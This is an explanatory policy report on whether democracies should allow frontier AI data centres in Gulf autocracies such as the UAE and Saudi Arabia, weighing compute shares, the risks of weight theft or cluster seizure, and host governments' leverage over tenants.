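# Should Democracies Keep Frontier AI Clusters Out of Autocracies?

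## What is a frontier AI cluster, and what is the dispute about?

A frontier AI cluster is a data centre, or a campus of several, with enough linked AI chips to train or run the most capable AI models at scale. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, puts the 2026 spending of America's biggest technology companies on such clusters at about $670 billion, or 2% of US GDP. Most frontier clusters are in the United States, but some of the largest planned elsewhere are in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, two Gulf monarchies with cheap energy and abundant capital. American companies supply the chips for these projects and intend to use much of the capacity. People in Washington and the AI industry have argued since at least 2024 over whether democracies should allow this.

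### Compute, training, inference and weights

In the AI industry, "compute" means the processing power of AI chips. Companies use it to train models and to run them. During training, many thousands of chips work on a single job for weeks or months, constantly exchanging results, and adjust billions of numbers in the model until it performs well. Running the finished model is called inference, whether it answers a person's question or powers a software agent that may work for hours. Much the same hardware can do both, so a site built for inference may later serve for training if the links between its chips are fast enough.

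A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model without knowing how its makers trained it. Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025), in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, point out that training can cost billions of dollars while the finished weights take up only a few terabytes. One large hard drive can hold them. Inference requires the weights on site, so a company that serves its model from Abu Dhabi has to load a copy there.

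Chips are harder to steal than model weights, but they can be misused without being moved, because a customer in another country can rent them over a network. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that an outsider could divert a cluster's computing power without removing any chips.

### Why people count in gigawatts

Builders usually describe a cluster by the electricity it draws. A chip count is not very informative because chips change with every generation, whereas a site's power supply is fairly fixed and often the hardest thing to get. One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which tracks construction through satellite images and permits, compares the biggest sites to small cities in power consumption and finds that some went from empty land to operation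 in under two years.

In *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, Epoch AI expects one gigawatt of the best-known Gulf project to cost $37.9 billion and to have the computing power of about two million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and analysts measure other chips by how many H100s would have the same computing power.

Power is an imperfect measure of compute, as the same entry shows. Epoch AI expects the first 200 MW to hold 253,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1,300 per megawatt. The remaining 800 MW should average about 2,200 per megawatt, presumably because the later buildings will get newer chips. A gigawatt in 2028 will therefore provide much more compute than a gigawatt in 2026, and two campuses with the same power rating can differ widely in what they can do.

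### Host state, owner and operator

A cluster can have ties to more than one country, so labels such as "Emirati compute" or "American compute" can mislead. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish the country where a firm has its headquarters from the country where the activity takes place. By their count, Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while four are located in Vietnam. They write that neither a firm's headquarters nor the location of its activity is enough to establish that a government has control.

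In Stargate UAE, a different party fills nearly every role. The UAE is the host state, and the builder is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Nvidia, an American firm, supplies the chips, which Epoch AI thinks G42 will probably own. OpenAI is the tenant and will run models on them.

It is not entirely clear who will operate the campus. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's press release *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that American companies "will operate the data centers". But according to the body of the same release, G42 will build the campus, which will then be "operated in partnership with several US companies". Under Lutnick's version, no G42 employee would need to hold an administrator's password.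 Under a partnership, some might, and much of the security argument depends on whether they do.

### What stands in the Gulf today

Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of a planned 5 GW campus on ten square miles of desert in Abu Dhabi. The American and Emirati presidents unveiled the campus on 15 May 2025. At full capacity, it could draw a quarter as much power as the UAE now uses, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

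According to Epoch AI's entry on the campus, updated on 23 November 2026, none of the planned 5,000 MW is operating yet. It expects the first 200 MW in December and the full first gigawatt around January 2028, but the evidence for these dates is thin. The newest satellite image in the entry is a year old and shows two partly built halls, with no clear sign of others. Epoch AI estimated the December date by comparing the halls' progress with that of a similar data centre in the emirate of Ajman, which was itself delayed by more than a year.

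The other four gigawatts may never be built on a single site. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and in March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses US troops and which Iran has also targeted. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, drew on six unnamed people, including a US official and a Western diplomat. Four of them said the project would now probably become a network of data centres across the country, and officials are considering putting some of the centres underground. The first phase should go ahead at its current site, with added protection against air attack. G42 told Reuters that work was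 progressing as planned.

Saudi Arabia started later, and its projects are more spread out. It is building through Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. In September, MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported that Humain and the developer DataVolt had begun building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea. The cloud provider Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for up to half of the first 100 MW (Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*). In Riyadh, Humain is seeking a builder for another 100 MW, with an option to double it, at an estimated cost of $1 billion (MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026). The largest plan is a 6 GW campus, for which a contractor won the infrastructure work in September (MEED's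 *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure*, 2026).

Humain's announcements add up to some 8 GW, perhaps with overlaps, but its October agreement with Nvidia covers at most 84 MW, about one per cent of that. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, Fortune, 2026) reports that the two companies will install around 27,000 chips and develop the capacity in phases, starting in the last quarter of 2026. An unnamed American customer is to get 50 MW of it, according to *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (The National, 2026). In November 2025, Elon Musk also announced a 500 MW data centre for his company xAI.

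The Gulf plans are still substantial. Patel and colleagues, writing before the war, forecast more than 6 GW of working data centre capacity in the Middle East by 2030. But as of December 2026, most of the Gulf clusters under debate have not been built, so governments can still change their decisions about them.

### Where the world's compute is

In Epoch AI's May 2025 count, the most familiar one, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China had 15%, while Germany, Japan and France played marginal roles. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's digest of estimates from Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, gives the same figures for the United States and China, less than 5% for the European Union, and about 5% for all other countries combined, including those in the Gulf.

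A newer estimate, published in October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, traces chips through customs records, whereas the older one counted known clusters. It finds that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. The remaining 18% is elsewhere, nearly twice the share in the older figures. Some of the difference may be chips in smaller data centres that a list of big clusters misses. Both estimates group the Gulf with countries such as Japan, Malaysia and India, and the Gulf's flagship cluster is only just starting up, so its own share is probably no more than a few per cent.

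The Chinese numbers are the least reliable. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the cluster data for China as a lower bound because it covers only verified systems. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute.

Europe's lack of computing power is easier to establish. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy found that Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres appear to have less computing power combined than one Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic. *Compute Forecast*, from the scenario project Europe 2031, projects little change, with Europe holding around 5% of the world's AI computing power in 2031, China 15%, and the rest of the world outside the United States 11%. If that is right, most of the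 growth outside the United States and China will happen in places like the Gulf.

Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Some of that compute is outside the United States.

Stargate UAE's first gigawatt, when finished, would equal 12% of the world's current stock of AI compute, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, growing 3.3-fold a year. But it will not be finished until about 2028. Two more years of growth at that pace, or at the 2.5-fold pace that Josh You found for recent chip sales in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, would reduce its share to between one and two per cent. One such site would not much change how the world's compute is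 distributed, but it could run a leading model for a great many users, which would require having the model's weights on site.

### How the Gulf monarchies rate as political systems

In this report, an autocracy is a state whose people cannot remove their rulers in free elections. Saudi Arabia and the UAE clearly qualify. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties every year, has long placed both in its lowest category, "Not Free", along with Qatar, Bahrain and Oman. V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, classes both as closed autocracies, the least democratic of its four types. The Saudi king appoints the members of the national consultative assembly. The UAE is a federation of seven emirates with hereditary rulers, who select the voters that elect half of an advisory council.

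Defenders of the Gulf projects seldom contest these ratings. They disagree with critics about how well a state's form of government predicts its conduct as a host.

### The dispute

American policy has changed direction several times. According to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*, the United States widened its chip export controls in 2023, backed a partnership between Microsoft and G42 in 2024, and then drafted a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration rescinded that rule and in May 2025 announced agreements with both Gulf states. According to Hancock, the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to both G42 and Humain that November, and the United States eased its restrictions on the UAE in July 2026. Some members of Congress now want to add tighter chip controls to the annual defence bill.

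Opponents of building in the Gulf argue that countries hosting the most powerful AI will help decide who controls it and how it is used, and that an autocracy with close ties to China is a bad place to keep model weights or large numbers of chips. Defenders reply that the UAE already hosts American bases, and that US power grids are reaching their limits while the Gulf has energy and money to spare. They also argue that inspections and good security can contain the risk of theft, and that a Gulf state turned away by the United States may buy from China instead. Both camps assume that the United States and its friends should stay ahead in a race to build more powerful AI. A third group opposes the race itself and considers a cluster in Texas about as dangerous as one in Abu Dhabi.

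## Why would it matter whether a democracy or an autocracy hosts the most powerful AI?

Opponents of Gulf clusters have to show why a site in Abu Dhabi is worse than one in Texas. Different writers stress different reasons, but put together, their argument runs like this:

1. The most capable AI may soon give those who control it decisive military and economic power.
2. That power depends on large amounts of compute.
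3. A state has some hold over the compute on its soil, whoever owns it.
4. Autocracies would use such power worse than democracies would.
5. Therefore, frontier clusters should stand in democracies.

Some of these writers also claim that a clear lead would give democracies time to make AI safe. Most of them were thinking of China, which develops its own frontier models. Parts of the argument are much weaker when the host is a small monarchy that develops few such models and mainly supplies land, power and money.

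### Could AI give decisive power?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the smartest people, to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, but a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage, and might even let a state destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used.

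Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more tentative in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He doubts that anyone can be confident nuclear deterrence would hold. He also fears that the leader in AI may keep extending its lead, since each generation of AI can help build the next.

The Gulf War shows how much a 20-year lead in military technology matters, but it isn't evidence that AI would produce one. New weapons need factories, materials and field tests, which do not speed up just because research does. Aschenbrenner admits that these limits could slow things down, but he argues that robots would eventually speed up the factories too, and that a decisive advantage does not require miraculous inventions.

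There is now some evidence for a weaker claim, that AI models have strategic consequences for nations. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and Amodei later called it proof of such consequences. The weaker claim is clearly right, but breaking into computer networks falls far short of disarming a nuclear power. It is a serious possibility that AI could give a country decisive power, but this has not been established. The possibility may be enough for the argument, because the losing side could not easily recover.

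### How much does a host gain from compute?

*Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes the usual argument for focusing on compute, which is that governments can control who gets chips because they are physical objects from a narrow supply chain, whereas ideas spread easily. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put China's AI chip production in 2025 at 1 to 4% of America's.

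Efficiency gains are the main reason to doubt the value of an advantage in compute. According to CNAS, the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match today's best model in two years with an eighth of the compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, little more than four months after OpenAI's comparable o1. CNAS replies that developers with more compute can use the same savings to train better models, run more experiments and serve more users. Both points seem right. An advantage in compute helps a country reach a new capability first and use it widely, but it will not keep that capability from others for long.

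The argument that the location of compute matters is weaker than the argument that compute itself matters. A host government can tax a cluster, inspect it and require local partners, and in the extreme case it could seize the cluster or shut it down. But Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy accept that a host does not automatically control the models trained on its soil, and that a model cut off from its developer's updates soon falls behind. Amodei likewise thinks a government could use a seized data centre to run frontier models at scale, but not to develop better ones.

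The argument has a gap, because the decisive power that Aschenbrenner describes would go to whoever leads in developing AI. A host without its own leading developer could at most gain the use of someone else's model for a while. That could still be dangerous if the model were capable enough, but less dangerous than the decisive power that makes the argument sound urgent.

### What could AI do for an autocrat?

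Autocrats have always needed other people. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that a growing economy requires skilled workers, who may demand political rights, and that an effective army can become a rival centre of power. Rulers also need officials to run the state, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that these officials can abandon or overthrow them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) similarly argues that police and soldiers can refuse orders, and that a government cannot do too much harm to the population from which it recruits them.

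Obedient machines could remove these constraints. Strikes lose their force if AI can do the strikers' jobs, and Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that new rulers could replace even the people who helped them take power. Aschenbrenner mainly fears that dictatorship could become permanent, because a ruler whose robotic army and police never disobeyed might not have to worry about a coup or revolt.

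AI may already be helping autocrats consolidate power. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, the political scientist Kaire (2026) argues that a new source of wealth lets a ruler bring in new allies and weaken established elites. In China, a close ally of Xi Jinping heads the commission overseeing science and technology, and the state promotes AI firms that follow Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. Kaire thinks no one yet knows how far this will go.

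AI also makes surveillance easier. Amodei gives the example of the US government, which could probably record all conversations in public places without violating the constitution, but until recently could not have sorted through the recordings. AI could transcribe them and estimate how loyal most citizens are.

China has gone furthest in using such tools, with mixed results. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) reports that recorded dissent in China kept rising as digital control deepened. In 2022, protests against pandemic lockdowns spread across the country despite heavy censorship. People also still found ways to act when employers didn't pay them or officials took their land.

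This is good evidence against the idea of total control, but it does not show that surveillance is useless. Carrozza and colleagues accept that there might have been more dissent without surveillance, and in Xinjiang the state has used digital monitoring to repress the Uyghurs on a huge scale. Most of the protests they list concern local grievances, which a regime can survive. Chinese surveillance also still relies on neighbourhood committees and local police, whereas in Aschenbrenner's scenario machines replace such people.

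*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because police can threaten a dissident but not an AI agent, and because automation may leave many citizens redundant and angry. Any government that could not control its AI would face the first problem, so it is a weak reason to trust autocracies with more AI.

Democracies can misuse AI as well. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems, including American licence plate readers, British facial recognition vans and the Chinese platform used in Xinjiang. They had expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ greatly between political systems, but found them in both democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations. Because they selected only systems used for surveillance, policing or information control, their comparison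 cannot show how often or how badly each kind of government abuses AI. Voters, courts and newspapers can stop a programme in a democracy, although they sometimes fail to. The claim that autocracies would use AI worse on average holds up.

### Are autocracies more likely to cause an accident?

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy compare autocratic AI development with two Soviet disasters, the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant and the drying up of the Aral Sea. They argue that in both cases the state set targets centrally and suppressed dissent, and officials were reluctant to report bad news.

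In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, the Turing Award-winning AI researcher Yoshua Bengio (2023) argues that dictators act on their own beliefs with too much confidence because they face no checks. He compares them to a machine-learning system that settles on one interpretation of its data, and democratic debate to one that weighs every plausible interpretation by its probability. He adds that a regime focused on keeping power will give less attention to risks for everyone else.

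The mechanism is plausible, but nobody cited here has measured its effect. Two Soviet examples are too few to show that autocracies have more accidents, and Bengio gives no accident rates by type of government. Japan was a democracy when reactors at Fukushima melted down in 2011. In a note, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy concede that democracies fail too, and claim only that they are better on average at airing dissent and correcting errors.

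A bigger problem with applying this to the Gulf is that the developer makes most of the decisions that worry Bengio, such as how to train a model and whether to release it. If OpenAI trains a model in the United States and runs it in Abu Dhabi, Emirati officials do not make those decisions. Secrecy in the host state could still matter after a security breach, since a local employee who noticed missing data might be afraid to report it. That is a reason to care who operates the site, but a much narrower one than the comparison with Chernobyl suggests.

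### Does the evidence from China apply to the Gulf?

Amodei, one of the best-known advocates of keeping autocracies behind in AI, ranks the threats of AI-enabled tyranny by severity. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies that compete in AI second, because they could turn the technology on their own people. He ranks non-democratic countries with large data centres below both, calling them a "fundamentally different and lesser risk". By this ranking, a cluster in Abu Dhabi is less worrying than abuse by democratic governments.

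The argument about workers and soldiers also applies differently in the Gulf, where rulers depend on their citizens less than most autocrats do. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, reports that the migrant share of the private-sector workforce ranges from 78% in Oman to 99% in Qatar. According to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026), the Gulf states rely on small, specialised militaries and foreign forces.

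So AI would mainly free these rulers from depending on foreign workers. Alexander expects much of the job loss to fall on migrants, who would then have to leave. Some governments would welcome this. Kuwait, for example, wants to cut migrants from 70% to 30% of its population. Citizens often hold clerical government jobs that AI could also replace, but the UAE, Qatar and Kuwait are rich enough to compensate them. Saudi Arabia, Oman and Bahrain have less to spend per citizen.

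Citizens in these monarchies receive welfare and public jobs, and in return accept having no say in government. *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil* (2026), from the Israeli research institute INSS, argues that rulers see AI revenue as a way to keep this bargain going after oil. But it also says that an AI industry needs highly skilled specialists, many of them foreign, and that rulers who depend on them may have to give them more influence.

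The UAE seems willing to use AI for surveillance. Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, oversees AI and the intelligence services. According to INSS, a popular Emirati messaging app turned out to be a government spying tool. In 2024, the government appointed 22 chief AI officers in branches including the police, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

But a ruler can get these tools without hosting a frontier cluster. Carrozza and colleagues describe ready-made surveillance packages that governments can buy, often from China, and the Emiratis and Saudis have developed their own language models. A campus where OpenAI serves foreign customers does not by itself give the host's police any of these tools. The fear of AI-supported autocracy is therefore mainly a reason to be careful about selling AI to autocrats. It is a reason not to let them host a cluster only if they can use it in ways that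 its American operators would forbid.

### Is it democracy or alignment that matters?

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy raise three political objections to concentrating clusters in the Gulf: its governments are close to China, they want AI for social control, and the region is volatile. Only the wish for social control has much to do with the form of government. CNAS also sorts countries more by their closeness to Washington than by their form of government. It wants to keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, and names Australia and the United Kingdom as trusted partners at the frontier. It treats India and Brazil, which are also democracies, as countries the United States still has to draw closer.

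Whether a host's form of government matters more than its alliance with the United States depends on the danger. A loyal autocracy with good security may be a safer host than a neutral democracy with poor security if the worry is that model weights or chips will reach China. But if the worry is repression, an autocracy's alliance with the United States does not help its own people.

Advocates could reply that democracies also make steadier allies. Alexander, who is optimistic about the Gulf, admits that its reliance on a few royals and officials sometimes leads to sudden policy reversals. But the United States reverses its policies too. According to INSS, Gulf states keep buying Chinese technology partly because a future US administration might cut off their chips. Democracies can also collapse, and Bengio warns that all of humanity could be in danger if that happened to a democracy that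 alone controlled the most advanced AI. He therefore wants several democracies to share the research. The same reasoning favours spreading clusters among them over leaving most in the United States.

### Would a lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner thinks that developers may have to slow down at a critical moment, perhaps for six months, to make sure they can control a new system. He calls this "cashing in" part of their lead over China, which could also mean moving compute from building stronger models to safety research. A two-year lead would leave time for such a pause, but developers with only a two-month lead would probably press on for fear of losing. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy agree that a tighter race would push democracies to cut corners.

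A lead makes such a pause possible but doesn't guarantee one, because American companies also compete with each other. A company two years ahead of China but two weeks ahead of its nearest American rival has little time to pause unless the government makes both companies wait.

The safety argument can favor building in the Gulf. If American developers use most of the compute in a Gulf cluster, it adds to their lead over China, and refusing to build there would shrink that lead unless they could build as quickly elsewhere. The argument counts against the Gulf only if enough chips, weights or computing time would leak to China to outweigh the gain.

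### What if AI's power grows gradually?

Georgetown University's *AI and Opportunities for Local Talent in the Gulf* found that AI had only a limited effect on Gulf labour markets by mid-2025. About 80% of individuals used it, but far fewer organisations did. AI has improved a lot since then, and slow adoption by companies is weak evidence of how quickly armies will adopt it. Still, if AI's power builds up over decades, a lead of a few months will not decide wars. Governments could also correct a poor choice of location more easily, because they could watch how a host behaves and withhold the next generation of chips if it behaves badly.

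Location would still matter if AI progressed gradually. If AI advances very fast, the outcome depends mostly on who develops the leading model, and no Gulf state does. If progress is slower, the countries that supply computing power year after year could gain the kind of influence that oil exporters have had. Gulf rulers are planning for this. According to INSS, they hope that the world will come to need their data centres as it once needed their oil, and that the United States will then have to keep defending them.

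## What could an autocratic host do with a cluster on its soil?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) describes three things a Middle Eastern government could do with a cluster on its territory. It could steal the model weights and perhaps pass them to China. It could seize the data centre and build its own AI there. It could also gain influence without doing either, because others would know that it might. He calls this an "irreversible security risk" and wants the clusters built in the United States or a close democratic ally.

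The passage is brief and gives little argument for its claims. Aschenbrenner explained his view more fully that same month to the podcaested Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. He said that companies considering the Gulf thought they were building clusters for products like ChatGPT, but that sites planned for three to five years ahead might be used to train and run superintelligence.

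He relies heavily on a comparison with nuclear weapons. He writes that making chips abroad is like having uranium deposits abroad, while putting the data centre abroad is like building and storing the bombs there. He would therefore accept chip factories in Japan and South Korea but prioritise data centres at home.

The comparison with nuclear weapons works better for the theft of a model than for the seizure of a cluster. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his forecasts, points out that a bomb needs scarce uranium or plutonium, while anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them without limit. In that respect a stolen model is worse than a stolen bomb. But a cluster, unlike a bomb, needs a constant supply of electricity and spare parts. The United States has also kept nuclear weapons in allied countries since the 1950s, guarded by its own troops, so location was never the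 only thing that mattered even for bombs.

"Irreversible" is also too strong for some of these dangers. Nobody can recall copied model weights, but they lose value as better models appear. Seized chips fall behind newer ones. The host's influence over a tenant lasts until the tenant can move elsewhere, and Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy estimate that a large American data centre takes about two years from approval to running its first chips.

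### How much computing power would be within the host's reach?

In the interview, Aschenbrenner imagines that Middle Eastern dictatorships host 25% of the compute and then seize it. Everyone else would have only three times as much, which he does not consider a comfortable margin.

In December 2025, OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a little over 200 MW, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. At that ratio, one gigawatt would power about 500,000 chips, and the full 5 GW planned in Abu Dhabi would power about 2.5 million. The Abilene campus has since grown to 824 MW and 1.02 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's count, or about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

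The total for the United States has to be estimated. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts recent growth in compute at 2.6-fold a year, so the world probably has around 40 million now. If the United States has 72% of that, as in the newer of the two estimates of national shares, it has about 30 million.

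| Size of site | GB200 chips | H100-equivalents | Compared with US capacity in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 100,000 | 0.25 million | just under 1% |
| 1 GW | 500,000 | 1.2 million | about 4% |
| 5 GW | 2.5 million | 6.2 million | about 20% |

The 20% figure counts all 5 GW planned for Abu Dhabi, which will take time to build. The first gigawatt, with about two million H100-equivalents, is due around January 2028. If American capacity keeps growing at the same rate until then, that gigawatt will equal 2 to 3% of it.

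Aschenbrenner's 25% is far beyond anything the Gulf has planned. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that AI data centres will use more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030. A quarter of that is 25 GW, or five Abu Dhabi campuses. Running them continuously would take about 220 terawatt-hours a year, over a quarter of the electricity the Gulf countries generated in 2023. If the 5 GW campus were finished by 2030, it would hold about 5% of the world's AI compute, and the ratio after a seizure would be 19 to 1.

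One gigawatt is a lot for a single company, though. OpenAI used about 1.9 GW in total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Losing a one-gigawatt site would hurt its tenant much more than it would hurt the United States.

### What would a government gain by seizing a cluster?

To seize the cluster in Abu Dhabi, the UAE government might only have to lock out the American tenant and any American operator. It might not need to take any foreign-owned property, because G42, which the UAE's national security adviser controls, is building the campus and will probably own the chips. A lockout would breach the Americans' contracts and the conditions on the chip imports.

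A host government that seized the cluster would have the buildings, the power and cooling equipment, the chips and the network that connects them, but it might not have the model's weights. While a model is running, its weights sit in the chips' memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. An operator with a few minutes' warning could shut the model down and delete the stored copies, possibly from another country, so force alone is a poor way to get a model. A government that planned ahead could cut the outside connection first, or secretly copy the weights beforehand, which is easier with physical access to the machines. The more dangerous case, which Aschenbrenner describes in the interview, is a host that has stolen the weights and also seized the chips to run them on.

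Without stolen weights, the host could still run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best of these, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The seized chips would let the host run many copies of such a model. But the Gulf states can already run open models on their own chips, so a seizure would let them run more copies without giving them a new ability.

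The host would also need engineers to replace failed parts, keep the network running and maintain the software that divides work among the chips. If many of them worked for American companies, they could leave or refuse to cooperate. The Emiratis have trained language models of their own, so a shortage of staff would probably delay them rather than stop them. The shortage would matter most for training a frontier model, because a fault in one part of the cluster can interrupt a job running on all of it.

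A rule that Gulf sites may only do inference would not stop the host from training models there. Aschenbrenner points out that reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from the results, uses chips much as inference does. An owner could also link separate sites later.

A host that seized a cluster would then have to keep it. Iran's attacks in March showed that drones can damage a data centre, and the United States, which has troops near the Abu Dhabi campus, could do the same to a seized cluster. Washington would also stop selling chips to the host.

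### How quickly would a seized cluster lose its value?

A seized cluster would fall behind the world's largest data centres well before its hardware wore out. Operators replace chips and servers every three to six years, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, while Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest now, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s. If that trend continues, the largest will have the equivalent of about five million H100s in January 2028, so the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would have about 40% of the leading site's compute when finished.

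Suppose the host starts with Aschenbrenner's quarter of the world's compute and receives no more chips, while everyone else's compute grows 2.6-fold a year. The ratio of everyone else's compute to the host's rises from 3 to 1 on the day of the seizure to about 8 to 1 after one year and 20 to 1 after two. If the ratio starts at a more realistic 19 to 1, it reaches about 50 to 1 within a year.

This is reassuring only if the contest lasts for years. Aschenbrenner expects automated AI researchers to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into about one year. After six months, his 3 to 1 ratio would have risen to a little less than 5 to 1, and that change might come too late to matter.

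Dwarkesh Patel also asked why the ratio should matter at all if what counts is having enough compute to run some threshold number of AI researchers, say 100 million. Aschenbrenner replied that a host with a third as much compute could run 33 million "extremely smart scientists", which might be enough to design biological weapons. By the same reasoning, a host at a 19 to 1 disadvantage could run about five million, which might also be enough if the models were as capable as Aschenbrenner expects. So the growth of compute elsewhere protects a lead over the host but does little to stop the host from misusing a dangerous model it already has.

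Phillips-Robins and colleagues' point that a model falls behind without its developer's updates applies to models that need human researchers to improve them. *Situational Awareness* describes a thief who steals an automated AI researcher and uses it to develop its successors. Developers already rely on AI for part of their research. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. A host that stole an automated researcher would have much less compute for experiments than the leading companies, so it would probably still fall behind, but more slowly than Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest.

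Seizure is therefore a poor choice for a ruler who expects AI to develop over many years, because he would get ageing chips and lose his supplier. It looks better to a ruler who has the weights and thinks the next few months will be decisive. So the rulers with the strongest motive to seize a cluster are those who agree with Aschenbrenner about how fast AI will advance.

### What could a host demand without seizing anything?

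A host also has milder ways to pressure a tenant. Besides taxes and rules on local partners, Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention requirements to keep certain data in the country and pressure to transfer know-how. They add that a company is easier to regulate and inspect once it has sunk money into buildings there. They also expect countries that provide the infrastructure to have substantial say over which safety tests models must pass, what values they embody and which uses are allowed.

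Control over electricity is the most direct of these powers. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to prioritize AI projects, which is one reason building there is so fast, but they could as easily have the utilities put one last. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy estimates that the 5 GW campus will need about a billion cubic feet of gas a day. That is a tenth of what ADNOC Gas, part of Abu Dhabi's state oil company, now supplies. On-site generators would not make the tenant independent if the same state supplied their fuel.

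A host could use this power without turning anything off. It could delay the permit for the next building, or claim to have found a problem with the grid connection while a company was deciding whether its model should answer questions about political prisoners. Inspections could serve the same purpose, and they would also give inspectors physical access to the machines.

Democratic hosts have most of these powers too. Legislators in several American states have proposed bills to block new data centres, and some members of Congress want a national moratorium. But bills are public, take months to pass and are open to legal challenge, whereas a request from a royal court to a company's chief executive may never become public.

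Of Aschenbrenner's three dangers, this kind of pressure seems the most likely, because the host breaks no contract and outsiders may never learn why a company gave in. It is also the least catastrophic, since a company can refuse a demand if it has enough capacity elsewhere.

### Could hosts gain the power of oil exporters?

Aschenbrenner notes how much America regretted depending on Middle Eastern oil in the 1970s. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make a related comparison with OPEC, the cartel of oil exporters. They think even a single-digit share of the world's AI infrastructure would give a country or bloc real power if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline.

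The rapid growth of compute weakens this threat. The world's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, or about 8% a month, so a loss of 5% would be replaced in about three weeks. Oil production has never grown nearly that fast. But the new chips would already have buyers, and the tenants of the closed site would have to outbid them. A host could therefore do serious harm to one American company without doing much to the American economy. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that 100 MW of recent Nvidia chips bring in nearly $200 million a month, so a company that lost a gigawatt could lose close to $2 billion in monthly revenue.

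A shutdown would also cost the host more than an oil embargo does. An exporter can sell withheld oil later, perhaps at a higher price, but an idle chip earns nothing and soon loses value as newer chips come out. In Abu Dhabi, many of the idle chips would probably belong to G42, so the Emiratis would lose money on their own investment in a project whose first gigawatt is expected to cost about $38 billion.

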